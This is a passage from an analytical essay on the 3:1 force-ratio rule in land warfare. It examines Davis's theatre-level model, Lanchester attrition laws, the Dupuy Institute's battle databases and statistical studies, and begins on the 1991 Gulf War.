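| Bold attacker | 15% | 15% | 0.5 | 17% | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| Nominal | 20% | 20% | 0.67 | 33% | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Cautious attacker | 30% | 30% | 0.67 | 25% | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Cautious attacker, defender partly forewarned | 30% | 45% | 0.67 | 25% | 2.1 | 4.3 |

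The defender keeps a third of his force in reserve in every case. The last two rows differ only in whether the defender has seen some of the attacker's preparations and moved troops to meet them. Doing so raises the break-even ratio from 1.8 to 2.1. An attacker who pressed equally hard everywhere would need the full 3:1. A very narrow attack needs the lowest ratio, but Davis points out that a breakthrough on a tiny part of the front may leave most of the defender's army and territory untouched.

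These results weaken Mearsheimer's argument that NATO could tolerate an overall ratio approaching 2:1, even if one accepts the 3:1 rule. In Davis's nominal case the Pact would not have needed to reach 3:1 in many places, and Hamilton's estimate of just under 1.8:1 was above break-even. Davis notes that estimates of the theatre ratio in the 1980s ranged from 1.5 to 2.2, almost the same range as his break-even ratios. By his account, the outcome would have depended on how NATO responded to warning and how ready the Pact's weakest reserve units were.

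Mearsheimer can reply that the square law assumes all 550 attackers on a main sector can fight at once. If the density limit Kupchan cites was real, the Pact could not have exceeded 2.6:1 against two defending divisions in the British sector, let alone reached 5.5:1. Davis's model has no such limit, so it probably understates what an attacker needs on a crowded front.

The model also covers battles in which the defender has no advantage, as in mobile warfare over open country. Soldiers on both sides are then equally effective, and the sector break-even ratio is 1:1. If the attacker concentrates on 30% of the front and keeps a ratio of 0.83 elsewhere, he breaks even at an overall force ratio of about 0.84, provided that he holds a smaller share in reserve than the defender. With equal reserve shares, the figure is about 0.9. An outnumbered attacker can therefore win such a war, though the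 defender can use the same opportunity to attack him. The attacker needs about 1.3:1 to keep his fractional losses to a quarter of the enemy's, and about 2:1 to keep them to a ninth. Davis thought anyone estimating what forces the United States would need in a major regional war should find these figures sobering.

### How fast reserves arrive

The low theatre ratios depend on the defender being slow to reinforce. In the ten-sector example, a reserve of one-third gives the defender another 500 men behind the line and the attacker about 820. Ignoring losses, if both send all their reserves to the two main sectors, 700 defenders face about 1,920 attackers there, and the ratio falls from 5.5:1 to 2.7:1. If both then also move everyone over from the quiet sectors, it falls to the theatre ratio of 1.6:1, well short of the 3:1 the attacker needs.

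The theatre break-even ratio therefore depends on how long the battle lasts compared with the time it takes to commit reserves and the time it takes to move troops from other sectors. Davis found that if the battle ends before the reserves arrive, the ratio stays around 1.5. In a longer battle the ratio rises steeply, because much of the fighting takes place at odds the attacker did not plan for.

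He expected reserves to arrive fairly quickly but transfers between sectors to take perhaps ten times as long. Roads and supplies slow transfers down, intelligence is confused, and sector commanders (or allied governments) are reluctant to give up troops. He concluded that a 3:1 rule for sectors becomes roughly 1.5:1 for the theatre. That conclusion depends on the battle being fast as well as transfers being slow. Once both sides have committed their reserves in the nominal case, the same equations give a break-even ratio of about 2.2, even if no troops have moved from the other sectors.

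The timing also explains why soldiers apply 3:1 at some levels and not at others. A division commander can often move a battalion to a threatened spot before the fight ends. An attacker then gains little by concentrating within the division's sector, so if a battalion-sized attack needs 3:1, a division-sized one needs about 3:1 too. But reinforcements from another general's sector usually arrive too late.

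A defender who can break off a battle and resume it further back gains time for his reserves. Davis thought this could be worth more than prepared positions, and that it helps explain why field officers have valued static defences less than analysts have. Retreat helps the defender more in Davis's analysis than in Epstein's model. Davis judged that a defence tied to the border, like NATO's, was feasible but needed more troops.

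### Chance, and when armies give up

If each defender is nine times as effective as each attacker, the square law predicts that two armies at exactly 3:1 will shrink in step until neither has anyone left. Actual casualties depend partly on luck, which makes this result almost impossible. Suppose three attackers face one such defender. The attackers have a combined firepower of 3 and the defender has 9, so the probability that the first casualty is an attacker is 9 in 12. With two attackers left, the probability that the next casualty is also an attacker is 9 in 11, and with one left it is 9 in 10. Multiplying the three gives the defender a 55% chance of surviving. A draw cannot happen, so the attackers win the other 45% of the time.

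At 3:1, the chances move closer to even as the forces get larger. A side that gets lucky early has better odds in the next exchange, so small differences tend to grow. Davis cites detailed simulations by Hans Hoffmann and others at the University of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces' university, to support the view that outcomes at 3:1 probably fall into two groups, clear victories and clear defeats. At the break-even ratio, each side would then have an even chance of a clear victory, and a stalemate would be unlikely.

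A planner needs to know how far above break-even his force must be to have, say, a 90% chance of winning. *Discrete Lanchester attrition models* (2024) defines this as the smallest numerical superiority that secures victory with a given probability. It gives exact answers only for very small forces, and leaves the case of unequal effectiveness, on which the 3:1 rule depends, for later work. A normal approximation gives a rough answer for larger forces. If each casualty is an independent random event and both sides fight to the end, 310 attackers have roughly a two-in-three chance of beating 100 defenders who are nine times as effective. At the same ratio, 3,100 attackers have about a 94% chance of beating 1,000 such defenders.

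In the model, then, individual luck nearly cancels out in large forces, and a slight edge over break-even makes victory almost certain. Real battles are less predictable than this, so the uncertainty that matters must come from events that affect many soldiers at once, such as bad weather, a surprise or a mistaken order. A planner who wants 90% confidence has to allow for these events, but cannot work out how much to allow from the model's random casualties.

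*On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) shows that the chance of the two sides becoming evenly matched at some stage is about twice the weaker side's chance of winning. This is because the weaker side must draw level before it can win, and from then on each side wins about half the time. If the weaker side has a 10% chance of victory, the stronger side leads from start to finish in about 80% of battles. In about another 10%, it loses its lead but still wins.

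Few armies fight to the last man, and the points at which they give up can matter as much as their effectiveness. Two studies have applied models that include these points, along with random losses, to the 3:1 rule. Kress and Talmor (1999), in *A new look at the 3:1 rule of combat*, used a model in which the chance of each loss depends only on the two sides' current strengths. Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, used a method from the physics of randomly moving particles. They say they reached the same conclusion as the earlier study, that 3:1 is the right threshold only for certain combinations of relative effectiveness and tolerance for losses.

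Under the square law alone, the force ratio an attacker needs depends on the losses each side will take before giving up. In Liang and Zhong's calculation, if both sides give up after losing 30% of their force, or both after losing 90%, 3:1 is break-even when each defender is nine times as effective as each attacker. If the attacker gives up at 30% and the defender at 50%, 3:1 is break-even when each defender is only 6.12 times as effective. With those same thresholds, an attacker facing defenders who are nine times as effective needs about 3.6:1. If the attacker instead gives up at 50% and the defender at 30%, the attacker needs only about 2.5:1.

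When Liang and Zhong added random effects, each side had about a 50% chance of winning at the critical value if their tolerances were equal. They call this a stalemate, though "even odds" is more accurate. When one side had an advantage, its chance of winning moved towards 50% as the battle went on, probably because a battle still undecided after a long fight was likely close. With tolerances of 30% and 50%, a 3:1 ratio still didn't favour the attacker even when the defender's effectiveness was somewhat below 6.12.

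That last result is doubtful, because the model contains too much randomness. To calculate the size of the random effects, Liang and Zhong assign the casualty rate of a whole force to each soldier and then add up the variance over all the soldiers. This makes the variance too large by a factor equal to the number of soldiers. It is also why they find that the size of the armies does not affect the odds, when it would affect them greatly if casualties were independent. The larger variance could be defended as representing weather and command errors, but only if it were estimated from battles. The values of 9 and 6.12 do not depend on the random effects and are sound.

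### Where the numbers come from

Models like these are good for exposing inconsistent beliefs. Someone who accepts 3:1 for every sector, the square law and a slow-moving defender cannot also believe that an attacker needs 3:1 across the theatre. But Davis assumed the ninefold advantage because it produces a 3:1 rule, so his results are not evidence that the rule is true. He wrote that people had discussed the rule for centuries but that authoritative sources justifying it in any detail were hard to find. He thought it holds approximately in modern mechanised combat when one force attacks head-on against an equally competent force in prepared positions on good ground.

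The theatre ratio depends on the break-even ratio assumed for each sector. If the sector ratio is 2:1, which means each defender is four times as effective as each attacker, the theatre ratio in Davis's nominal case falls from 1.6 to 1.2. If the sector ratio is 1.5:1, the theatre ratio is about 1.0, and the attacker needs no overall advantage.

The square law is also an assumption. It suits aimed fire, such as tanks against tanks in the open. If gunners fire blindly into an area, they hit more when the area contains more targets. Relative losses then vary with the force ratio rather than its square, which gives Lanchester's linear law. Other models lie in between, including two of RAND's theatre simulations, in which relative losses varied with the force ratio to the power of about 1.6. Davis says this figure came from loose fits to historical data and approximate theory. The table shows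 what each law implies if 3:1 is break-even in a sector and everything else is as in the nominal case.

| Law | Power of the force ratio | Defender's advantage implied by 3:1 | Theatre break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 2 | 9 | 1.6 |
| RAND simulations | 1.6 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Linear law | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |

Under the linear law, the attacker loses three men for each defender killed, whatever the local odds. Concentrating his forces may still get him through the line, but it doesn't reduce his losses in breaking through. The gap between 3:1 and 1.6:1 therefore results as much from the square law as from the attacker's freedom to choose where to attack.

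Attempts to estimate the power from battle data have given no stable answer. MacKay reports that the square law fits the battle of Kursk poorly and that the best-fitting power varies enormously between battles. One analysis, by Dean Hartley, implies a power of only 0.7, which would make numbers matter less than they do under the linear law. MacKay is not surprised by the poor fit. The law describes a continuous mêlée, in which few people keep accurate daily records, while battles with good records are more likely to have been a series of small, separate fights. A study that Davis cites instead simulated individual tanks, whose chance of a kill depended on range. It found that the square law was a reasonable approximation when the two sides approached each other head-on over flat, featureless ground, where a defender has the least to gain from terrain.

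Analysts often convert a mixed force into one score, such as armoured division equivalents, and then square that score when they apply the law. MacKay shows that this is a mistake, because only the number of units should be squared, not their effectiveness. Suppose that a force has 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks, and each tank is worth 30 soldiers. The score is 1,600, and squaring it gives 2.56 million. The correct calculation multiplies 1,020² by the average effectiveness of the units, which gives 1.63 million. The common method overstates the strength of this force by 57%. Davis knew of the problem but assumed that suitable scores could be found.

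Planning software has to use some set of numbers anyway. In *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025) describe a program from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that proposes where a battalion commander should place his platoons. They tested it on a scenario near Norrtälje, Sweden, where 16 enemy platoons advance along several roads and the defender can post platoons at any of 14 places. With 16 platoons of his own, he would have about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible deployments. The program simulates a few hundred, keeps the best, and alters and recombines them. For ten platoons, it needed about 4,500 simulations, which took less than eight minutes on average.

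Each simulated fight takes its losses from tables used at the US Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth, which list percentages by force ratio and type of battle. The force ratio compares scores for each type of unit. The program applies the table again and again until one side is down to 30% of its original strength, and it ignores terrain and weather. For a deliberate attack on a deliberate defence, the table gives these losses:

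| Attacker : defender | Attacker's losses | Defender's losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 20% | 20% |
| 1:1 | 40% | 15% |
| 2:1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3:1 | 15% | 30% |
| 4:1 | 10% | 60% |

Losses in this table are equal at 2:1, so that is the break-even ratio, and an attacker at 3:1 has a clear advantage. The table comes from the same college whose 1991 student text gave the defender an even chance at 3:1. In the Norrtälje scenario, the defender needed seven platoons to stop the attacker's 16. By the program's own scores, the attacker had an advantage of about 1.7:1.

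The table also contains entries that cannot all be right. An attacker with half the defender's strength loses 20%, but one with equal strength loses 40%. Schubert and colleagues also list the same type of battle from the defender's side, and there an attacker with half the defender's strength loses 65% and inflicts 10%. The attacker's losses thus depend on which side the user has labelled as friendly. A staff officer checking a single plan by hand would probably notice. A program that compares thousands of deployments may select one because of such an entry, and the officer who receives the recommendation sees only the deployment and its score. A consistency check would catch such errors, but choosing between a break-even ratio of 2:1 and one of 3:1 requires evidence from battles. The Dupuy Institute has compared RAND's version of the rule with several hundred of them.

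## What the records of past battles show

The staff college's loss table implies a break-even ratio of 2:1, Epstein's historical figure was 1.5:1, and RAND's version of the rule is 3:1. Records of past battles can help us choose between these ratios. Trevor Dupuy began collecting such records systematically in 1962, when he founded the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO), and the Dupuy Institute has continued the work.

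### How researchers built the databases

The institute's main database for modern war covers 752 engagements between 1904 and 1991, fought by forces of about a division, typically 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers. Researchers estimate the strength and losses of both sides in each engagement and judge who won. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Category Force Ratios* page, HERO's vice-president, Curt Johnson, estimated that researching one engagement took about three working days. Christopher Lawrence, the institute's president, thinks six is closer if the time includes research in original records. At those rates, the 137 engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44 alone would have taken one person between 1.6 and 3.3 years.

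The records are also incomplete and sometimes contradict each other. In an article reprinted on the Dupuy Institute's *Tag Force Ratios* page, James Taylor of the Naval Postgraduate School explains that Dupuy's researchers had to fill the gaps with military judgement.

The Dupuy Institute knows both the force ratio and the outcome for 672 of the 752 engagements. Of these, 576 are from the Second World War, 51 from the Arab-Israeli wars of 1956 to 1973, and only 25 from the First World War. All but ten of the Second World War cases date from 1943 to 1945, according to the institute's *Category War by Numbers* page. The fighting around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943 accounts for 180 of the 672 cases, and together with the Italian campaign it makes up almost half. The database therefore mainly records how a few armies fought from 1943 to 1945.

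A win means that the attacker accomplished his mission, which he can fail to do even if he gains ground. In October 1956 an Israeli force with 4.57 times the Egyptians' strength attacked at Abu Ageila and advanced 15 km in three days. The institute codes this as a defeat because the Israelis were supposed to reach the Suez Canal in support of the British and French, and the Egyptians delayed them. At Jebel Libni in June 1967, the Israelis attacked at 3.6:1 and advanced 5 km, but the Egyptians withdrew successfully, as they had intended. The institute codes this as a draw, and its tables count draws as attacks that the attacker did not win. Another researcher could reasonably have coded both engagements as Israeli victories.

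### Win rates by force ratio

The main results come from the Dupuy Institute's test of the Army's rule against this database. The middle column of the table below covers all usable cases. The last column omits 102 engagements, all from the Second World War, that the institute classes as limited attacks or limited actions.

| Force ratio | Attacker won, all usable cases | Attacker won, without limited attacks |
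|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% of 2 | 0% of 2 |
| 0.25–0.49 | 22% of 9 | 25% of 8 |
| 0.50–0.99 | 42% of 77 | 52% of 62 |
| 1.00–1.49 | 55% of 150 | 62% of 133 |
| 1.50–1.99 | 59% of 123 | 66% of 108 |
| 2.00–2.49 | 71% of 56 | 80% of 49 |
| 2.50–2.99 | 83% of 53 | 83% of 48 |
| 3.00–3.49 | 69% of 48 | 70% of 40 |
| 3.50–3.98 | 77% of 30 | 76% of 29 |
| 4.06–5.87 | 65% of 66 | 73% of 55 |
| 6.06–7.90 | 88% of 17 | 88% of 17 |
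| 8.20–17.87 | 100% of 22 | 100% of 17 |
| 56.20–109.98 | not listed | 100% of 2 |

The middle column adds up to 653 cases, so 19 of the 672 are missing. Two must be the engagements above 56:1 in the last column. The other 17 must be limited attacks, and the institute does not give their ratios or results. The perfect record above 8:1 therefore applies only to the cases listed.

Attackers generally won more often when they outnumbered the defender by more, but the improvement was uneven. They won 39% of the time when outnumbered, 57% between 1:1 and 2:1, and 77% between 2:1 and 3:1. Their win rate then fell to 69% between 3:1 and 6:1. Above 6:1, they nearly always won.

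Chance could explain the surprising drop from 83% to 69% at 3:1. Attackers won 44 of 53 battles in one row and 33 of 48 in the other. If their underlying chance of winning were the same in both rows, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eleven. In the rows with 17 or 22 cases, changing two or three results can move the percentage by more than ten points.

The institute had a good reason for removing the limited attacks. In many of them, a division sent forward a single battalion to probe the defence, so counting the whole division overstates the force ratio in the actual fight. But most of the attacks it removed did not succeed. In the 28 limited German attacks at Kharkov and Kursk, the Germans won five, lost two and drew 21. If some of these commanders had meant to attack in earnest and stopped after a first repulse, the last column makes attackers look more successful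 than they were.

### Testing the versions of the 3:1 rule

About two-thirds of the attackers' victories in the table came at less than 3:1, which does not fit the familiar version of the rule, that an attacker needs 3:1 to win. Attackers with between three and six times the defender's strength still failed about three times in ten, so a 3:1 advantage did not make success a safe assumption.

Nothing in the table supports the version of the rule that gives each side an even chance at 3:1, either. The Army has strengthened that version since the student text of 1991. The 2014 edition of FM 6-0 gave a defender facing an attacker about three times as strong "over a 50 percent probability" of success, and presented this as historical. The Dupuy Institute objects that attackers won more than half the time at ratios between 1:1 and 1.49:1. At 3:1 to 3.49:1, attackers won 33 of 48 engagements. If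 each side had an even chance, attackers would win that many or more less than 1% of the time. This calculation treats each engagement as a separate trial, but many involved the same armies in the same campaign, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the figure suggests.

The other three versions concern losses. In RAND's version, both sides lose the same fraction of their force at 3:1. The Dupuy Institute tested this by dividing the attacker's daily percentage loss by the defender's in the 98 modern engagements with ratios between 2.5:1 and 3.5:1. If the rule held, the result would be close to 1. According to the institute's *Tag 3-1 Rule* page, it was between 0.5 and 2 in only 19 engagements. In 71 it was below 0.5, meaning the attacker lost less than half as large a share of his force as the defender. On average, the attackers lost about 1.4% of their force a day and the defenders about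 6.1%.

Armies using Soviet doctrine were an exception. Eight of their 14 attacks fell within the range of 0.5 to 2, compared with 11 of the other 84. The institute suspects that RAND's version reflects Soviet experience against a more effective German army. If so, it would be a poor assumption for American attacks. It would be a fair one for a Soviet attack on NATO, as long as the Soviet army was no better in the 1980s than in the 1940s. RAND nevertheless built it into a general campaign model, which the US Army War College has used in training.

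The institute counts prisoners as losses, and a defender whose line breaks may lose many men as prisoners after the fighting is effectively over. Some of the attackers' advantage in losses therefore results from winning. RAND's rule described how fast two forces wear each other down while both are still fighting, so the data are stronger evidence against it as a forecast of total losses than as a description of losses during the fighting.

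In absolute numbers, attackers lost fewer than half as many men as defenders in 44 of the 98 engagements, between half and twice as many in 30, and more than twice as many in 24. Equal losses, which the 1967 umpires' manual assumed for armour at 3:1, are closest to the middle of the half-to-twice range. Epstein's exchange ratio of 1.5 also falls within that range, while the ratio of 3 that the RAND version requires is above it. But loss ratios varied so widely between engagements that no single figure is much use for predicting a battle.

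The Dupuy Institute also plotted force ratios against exchange ratios for 628 modern engagements, and for 243 battles fought between 1600 and 1900. It describes the modern plot as mostly noise, with no clear pattern supporting any of the three casualty rules. Its explanation is that the force ratio is one of several things that determine who wins, and that winning in turn affects the losses. The institute goes too far when it also takes the plots as evidence against Lanchester's square law. Under that law, an attacker at 3:1 loses three men for each defender lost if the defenders are nine times as effective, but only one for every three defenders lost if both sides are equally effective. If effectiveness varies this much from battle to battle, a plot that leaves it out will look like noise whether or not the law is right.

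### Which armies were attacking

The table compares troop numbers without accounting for how well the two sides fought. This can mislead: someone who saw only the Arab-Israeli cases might conclude that attackers do better when outnumbered. In the Dupuy Institute's *Post-World War II Cases from the Division-level Database*, attackers with between 0.54 and 0.97 times the defender's strength won 13 of 17 engagements, while those with between three and six times the defender's strength won three of 11.

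The explanation is that the Israelis made 16 of the 17 outnumbered attacks, while Arab armies made nine of the 11 attacks at high odds. Israeli forces won 27 of their 33 attacks overall. Arab forces won six of 18, and none at less than about 3.9:1. Arab armies did better the more they outnumbered the Israelis, but this does not show in the combined figures. "Quality" here includes Israeli air superiority as well as training and leadership, although Egyptian air defences were very good in 1973.

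The Eastern Front allows a cleaner comparison because the two armies attacked each other over the same ground in the same months, with roughly equivalent weapons. In attacks around Kharkov and Kursk at odds between 1:1 and 1.5:1, the Germans won 30 of 34 and the Soviets won 4 of 21. At these odds, which army was attacking mattered much more than any plausible change in the ratio would have.

One way to reduce the problem is to remove the wars in which one army was far more effective than the other. Subtracting the published counts for Kharkov and Kursk, the Arab-Israeli wars and the 1991 Gulf War from the table of all usable cases leaves 407 engagements, most of them between the Western Allies and Germany or Japan. The win rates for these engagements follow. They may be off by about a point because the institute rounded its percentages.

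| Force ratio | Attacker won |
|---|---|
| 0.25–0.49 | 0% of 4 |
| 0.50–0.99 | 25% of 24 |
| 1.00–1.49 | 46% of 82 |
| 1.50–1.99 | 55% of 88 |
| 2.00–2.49 | 73% of 40 |
| 2.50–2.99 | 82% of 34 |
| 3.00–3.49 | 67% of 36 |
| 3.50–3.98 | 83% of 23 |
| 4.06–5.87 | 66% of 44 |
| 6.06–17.87 | 94% of 32 |

Numerical advantage now matters more. The win rate at 0.5 to 0.99:1 falls from 42% to 25%, because Israeli and German attacks had raised it. The attacker needs a ratio of about 1.5:1 for an even chance of winning, up from about 1:1. The dip at 3:1 to 3.49:1 remains, mainly because British forces in Italy won only three of their ten attacks in that band. Without those ten attacks, the win rate is 81%, almost the same as in the row above.

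Two smaller groups of battles support a figure between 1.5:1 and a little over 2:1. The American Civil War has the most closely matched opponents in the institute's older database, because both armies drew their senior officers mainly from West Point and had similar weapons, training and doctrine. Another Dupuy Institute page, *Category Force Ratios*, lists 49 Civil War battles. Attackers won ten of 40 at less than 2:1, three of six between 2.1:1 and 2.3:1, and all three at 3:1 or more. In Italy, American forces won 43% of their 56 attacks on the Germans at less than 2:1 and 12 of their 14 attacks at higher ratios.

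If the ratio for a single sector is 1.5:1 to 2:1, an attacker in Davis's nominal case needs about 1.0 to 1.2 times the defender's strength across the whole theatre. Davis measured break-even by losses and these records measure it by victories, so this estimate assumes that both sides give up after losing the same share of their men. On this evidence, Mearsheimer's starting point of 3:1 for each breakthrough battle was probably too high for the average attack, although the records do not separate breakthroughs against fully prepared positions from other attacks.

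### Why the table is not a recipe

Yigit (2000), in *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes*, points out that a battle usually takes place only if each side believes it has some chance. Because the commanders in the database chose when to attack, a planner cannot determine his chance of winning just by looking up his force ratio.

An example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that commanders at a force ratio of 1:1 have 100 opportunities to attack. In 30 of them they have surprise or some other advantage and would win 80% of the time. In the other 70 they would win 20% of the time. If they attacked at every opportunity, they would win 38 times out of 100. If they took all 30 good opportunities and only ten of the poor ones, they would win 26 times out of 40, or 65%. A historian would then record a win rate of 65% at 1:1, but a general who attacked just because the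 ratio was 1:1 would win much less often.

The 243 older battles probably show this effect. Attackers with less than half the defender's strength won seven of 13 battles (54%), while those with between 1 and 1.5 times the defender's strength won 56%. The Dupuy Institute suggests that outnumbered attackers often had better morale, training or position. Numbers must still have mattered, but generals who attacked while outnumbered probably had good reasons. Small samples also make the pattern harder to interpret. Attackers in the same database won all five battles at between 3:1 and 3.5:1 but lost both battles at about 3.75:1.

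Selection can also make large forces look ineffective. Commanders send more troops against stronger positions, so high ratios tend to go with difficult attacks. On Okinawa and in Manila in 1945, American forces won all 20 of their attacks on the Japanese at ratios below 2.9:1, but failed in about a fifth of their attacks at ratios between 2.9:1 and 3.9:1. In Yigit's data, 21,247 Americans failed in one attack on 3,000 Japanese at Kakazu and Tombstone, on Okinawa. American commanders needed large forces there because the Japanese had dug into the ridges.

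Selection raises the win rate at low odds and lowers it at high odds, so the win rate in the table rises less with the force ratio than it would if generals attacked at random. Adding troops to a particular attack therefore probably improves its chances by more than the table suggests. By the same reasoning, a force attacking under average conditions would need more than 1.5:1 for an even chance. The records cannot show how much more, because nobody recorded the attacks that commanders considered but rejected.

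### Dupuy's adjustments for circumstances and quality

Dupuy thought a head count had to be adjusted before it could explain anything. His method first scores each weapon by its theoretical lethality and by how widely troops spread out in the period. The analyst adds up the scores, adjusting for terrain, weather and the enemy's weapons. Antitank guns, for instance, count for less when the enemy has few tanks. He then multiplies the total by factors for posture, surprise and other circumstances. Dupuy estimated that defending multiplies a force's strength by between about 1.3 and a little over 3, depending on the terrain and the time available to prepare. By his figures, even a hasty defence in gently rolling country with some vegetation makes a force more than 50% stronger.

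The result is a theoretical ratio of combat power. Dupuy also scored each side on the actual outcome, by how far it accomplished its mission, how much ground it gained or held, and how many casualties it suffered and inflicted. His measure of the two sides' quality, the combat effectiveness value, is the ratio from these scores divided by the theoretical ratio.

Dupuy worked through the battle of Antietam (1862) in an article reprinted on the Dupuy Institute's *Tag theory* page. The Union general George McClellan attacked Robert E. Lee's Confederates with 89,000 men against 39,000, a ratio of nearly 2.3:1. Allowing for Lee's defensive position reduced this to a theoretical combat power ratio of 1.4:1. Lee's ratio was the inverse, 0.71, so he should have lost. Dupuy scored the actual result as 1.16:1 in Lee's favour, because Lee held the battlefield. Lee's effectiveness value was therefore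 1.16/0.71, or 1.63. Dupuy believed that the soldiers on the two sides were equally good, so he attributed the difference to the generals and rated Lee at 10 and McClellan at 6.

Dupuy calculated this effectiveness value from the outcome it is supposed to explain, so multiplying Lee's theoretical 0.71 by 1.63 only returns the 1.16 he started from. His principle that the side with more combat power always wins therefore cannot fail in a battle whose effectiveness value he calculated this way. Mearsheimer's use of Dupuy's formula on Epstein's nine battles has the same problem wherever the effectiveness values came from those battles.

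The effectiveness value also includes any error from the earlier steps. The theoretical ratio of 1.4:1 implies that Lee's position made his army about 1.63 times as strong, which happens to be the same number as his effectiveness value. If the right figure was 2, which is well within Dupuy's own range, the theoretical ratio would be 1.14:1 and Lee's effectiveness value would drop to 1.32. About half of his supposed superiority as a general would then be due to good ground. Luck, bad intelligence and miscounted troops would affect the value in the same way.

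The method is more reliable when an analyst estimates the value from one set of battles and applies it to another. Dupuy found that the Israelis had an average effectiveness value of 1.75 against the Egyptians in 1967 and 1.98 in 1973. Two similar figures from wars six years apart suggest that he was measuring something lasting. A planner in early 1973 could have used the first figure to predict the next war and been roughly right. Dupuy also put the Germans at about 1.2 against the Western Allies, and at 2.4 against the Soviets in one corps's offensive at Kursk. He noticed that the two sides' casualties per enemy soldier tended to differ by a factor of about the square of these values. This pattern supports the values less than it seems to, because casualties are among the things he used to score the result.

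Other modellers have borrowed parts of Dupuy's system without the rest. Taylor warned that Dupuy's curves for losses and rates of advance are valid only with Dupuy's own weapon scores and adjustments, because he derived them together. Two large American campaign models used some of Dupuy's historical results with force ratios calculated in other ways. More recently, developers working for the US Joint Staff built a training tool on Dupuy's tables. According to the Dupuy Institute, they checked the tool's results against three American fights with Iraqi forces and against the 3:1 rule itself. The last check assumes that the rule is correct, so it cannot show that the tool is accurate.

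### Statistical studies of the Army's data

In their theses, two officers at the Naval Postgraduate School statistically analysed databases kept by the US Army's analysis agency. The databases cover many of the same battles as the institute's, so the theses are a better check on the institute's conclusions than on its data.

Yigit used a set of 660 battles from 1600 to 1982 and kept those from the larger campaigns. Attackers won 68% of the time at 3:1 or more, 66% at 2.5 to 3:1, 62% at 2 to 2.5:1, and 61% at 1.5 to 2:1. Below 1.5:1 they won about half the time, even when outnumbered. The ratio at which attackers have an even chance is again far below 3:1, but outnumbering the defender seems to matter less than in the institute's table. One likely reason is that Yigit mixed battles of very different sizes, from a First World War fight with 155 defenders to offensives by a million men. A 2:1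 ratio across a whole front is different from a 2:1 ratio at one farm, and combining them obscures the effect of each.

Yigit also fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how a probability changes with another quantity. For battles above 1.5:1, the fitted curve puts an attacker's chance of winning at 68% at 2:1 and 73% at 3:1. The thesis presents its p-values as tests of whether the force ratio matters. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.) But Yigit calculated them from a measure of how well the whole model fits the data, which doesn't test whether the force ratio matters. The win rates are more reliable than the conclusions drawn from the p-values.

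In *A Theory and Model for the Planning of Land Combat*, Schwartz (1990) studied 260 battles from 1937 to 1982. Neither the ratio of troops nor the ratio of artillery significantly predicted whether an attack succeeded, but the ratio of tanks did. The estimated chance of success rose by about half as the tank ratio went from below 1:1 to 5:1, with smaller gains beyond about 3:1. Schwartz concluded that tanks were the best measure of combat power.

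This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Schwartz tried many models, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance. The p-value for the tank ratio ranged from 0.02 to 0.09 depending on what else was in the model, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05. He also sorted each ratio into ten categories and ignored their order, which makes a gradual effect harder to detect, so the lack of a significant result for troop numbers does not show that they had no effect.

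Schwartz found that the defender's posture was the most important factor apart from the force ratio. Attacks succeeded least often against hasty defences, which one would expect to be the easiest to beat. The success rate was 52% against these, compared with 63% against fortified defences and 75% against prepared ones. He suggested that attackers take time to prepare before assaulting a prepared position, but often rush at a hasty one before reinforcements arrive. Terrain had no significant effect, which he also attributed to attackers' choices, since a commander who disliked the ground could usually decline to attack unless he had some other advantage.

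Schwartz also tried a modified version of Dupuy's method, with weapon scores and multipliers for terrain, posture and surprise, but it did not produce significant results. This was not a full test, because the version left out the effectiveness value for each army, and Schwartz doubted whether one set of scores could suit weapons from 1937 to 1982. But it suggests that much of the explanatory power in Dupuy's system comes from the effectiveness values, the part Dupuy inferred from the outcomes. When Schwartz put the nationality of the attacker and defender into his models instead, they became highly significant.

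How well nationality predicts the outcome also depends on which battles are counted. Soviet attacks on the Germans succeeded 87% of the time in Schwartz's data, but only 25% of the time (13 of 52) in the Dupuy Institute's records of Kharkov and Kursk. Schwartz's Eastern Front battles run to the end of the war and include operations much larger than a division, such as the offensives that drove the Germans back. The institute's battles come from a few months of 1943, when Soviet divisions were often counterattacking at close to even odds. The Soviet army could lose most of its division-level attacks and still win the campaign, because it had more divisions to send.

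## What the Gulf War and the war in Ukraine show

Battle databases can show that one army usually beat another at the same odds, but not what the winner did differently. Some recent campaigns are documented well enough to find out. In 1991, American units attacked larger Iraqi forces and destroyed them with almost no losses. In 2022, a Russian force with a reported 12:1 advantage failed to take Kyiv.

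### The ground war of 1991

In early 1991 a US-led coalition of about 795,000 troops drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait with six weeks of bombing and a few days of ground fighting. The force ratio for the whole theatre is unknown because nobody knows how many Iraqi troops remained to fight. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) puts even the lowest estimates in the hundreds of thousands. The coalition would have outnumbered 200,000 Iraqis by about 4:1 and 500,000 by about 1.6:1.

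The Coalition had 240 dead among 795,000 soldiers, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in 1967 was more than ten times as high. Many of the Coalition's soldiers never came near the enemy, so the record of the US VII Corps, which met the heaviest resistance, is a better measure of the fighting. It destroyed up to 1,350 tanks and 1,224 armoured troop carriers, while it had 47 dead and lost at most 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire. The closest published forecast of Coalition casualties was about three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

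Local force ratios explain little of this. The Dupuy Institute's database has 15 engagements from the war, at ratios from 0.2:1 to 3.26:1. The only four attacks that failed were Iraqi, including one at about 3:1 at Khafji in Saudi Arabia.

The best-documented fight took place on 26 February near a map line called 73 Easting. Three American cavalry troops (units of about company size) with 68 armoured vehicles drove through a sandstorm into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, waiting in prepared positions. They destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire. The American force ratio, counted in vehicles, was about 0.6:1. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked a Guard brigade of about the same size and destroyed its armour in 40 minutes, killing 340 Iraqis without losing a soldier.

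### Technology, Iraqi mistakes, or both

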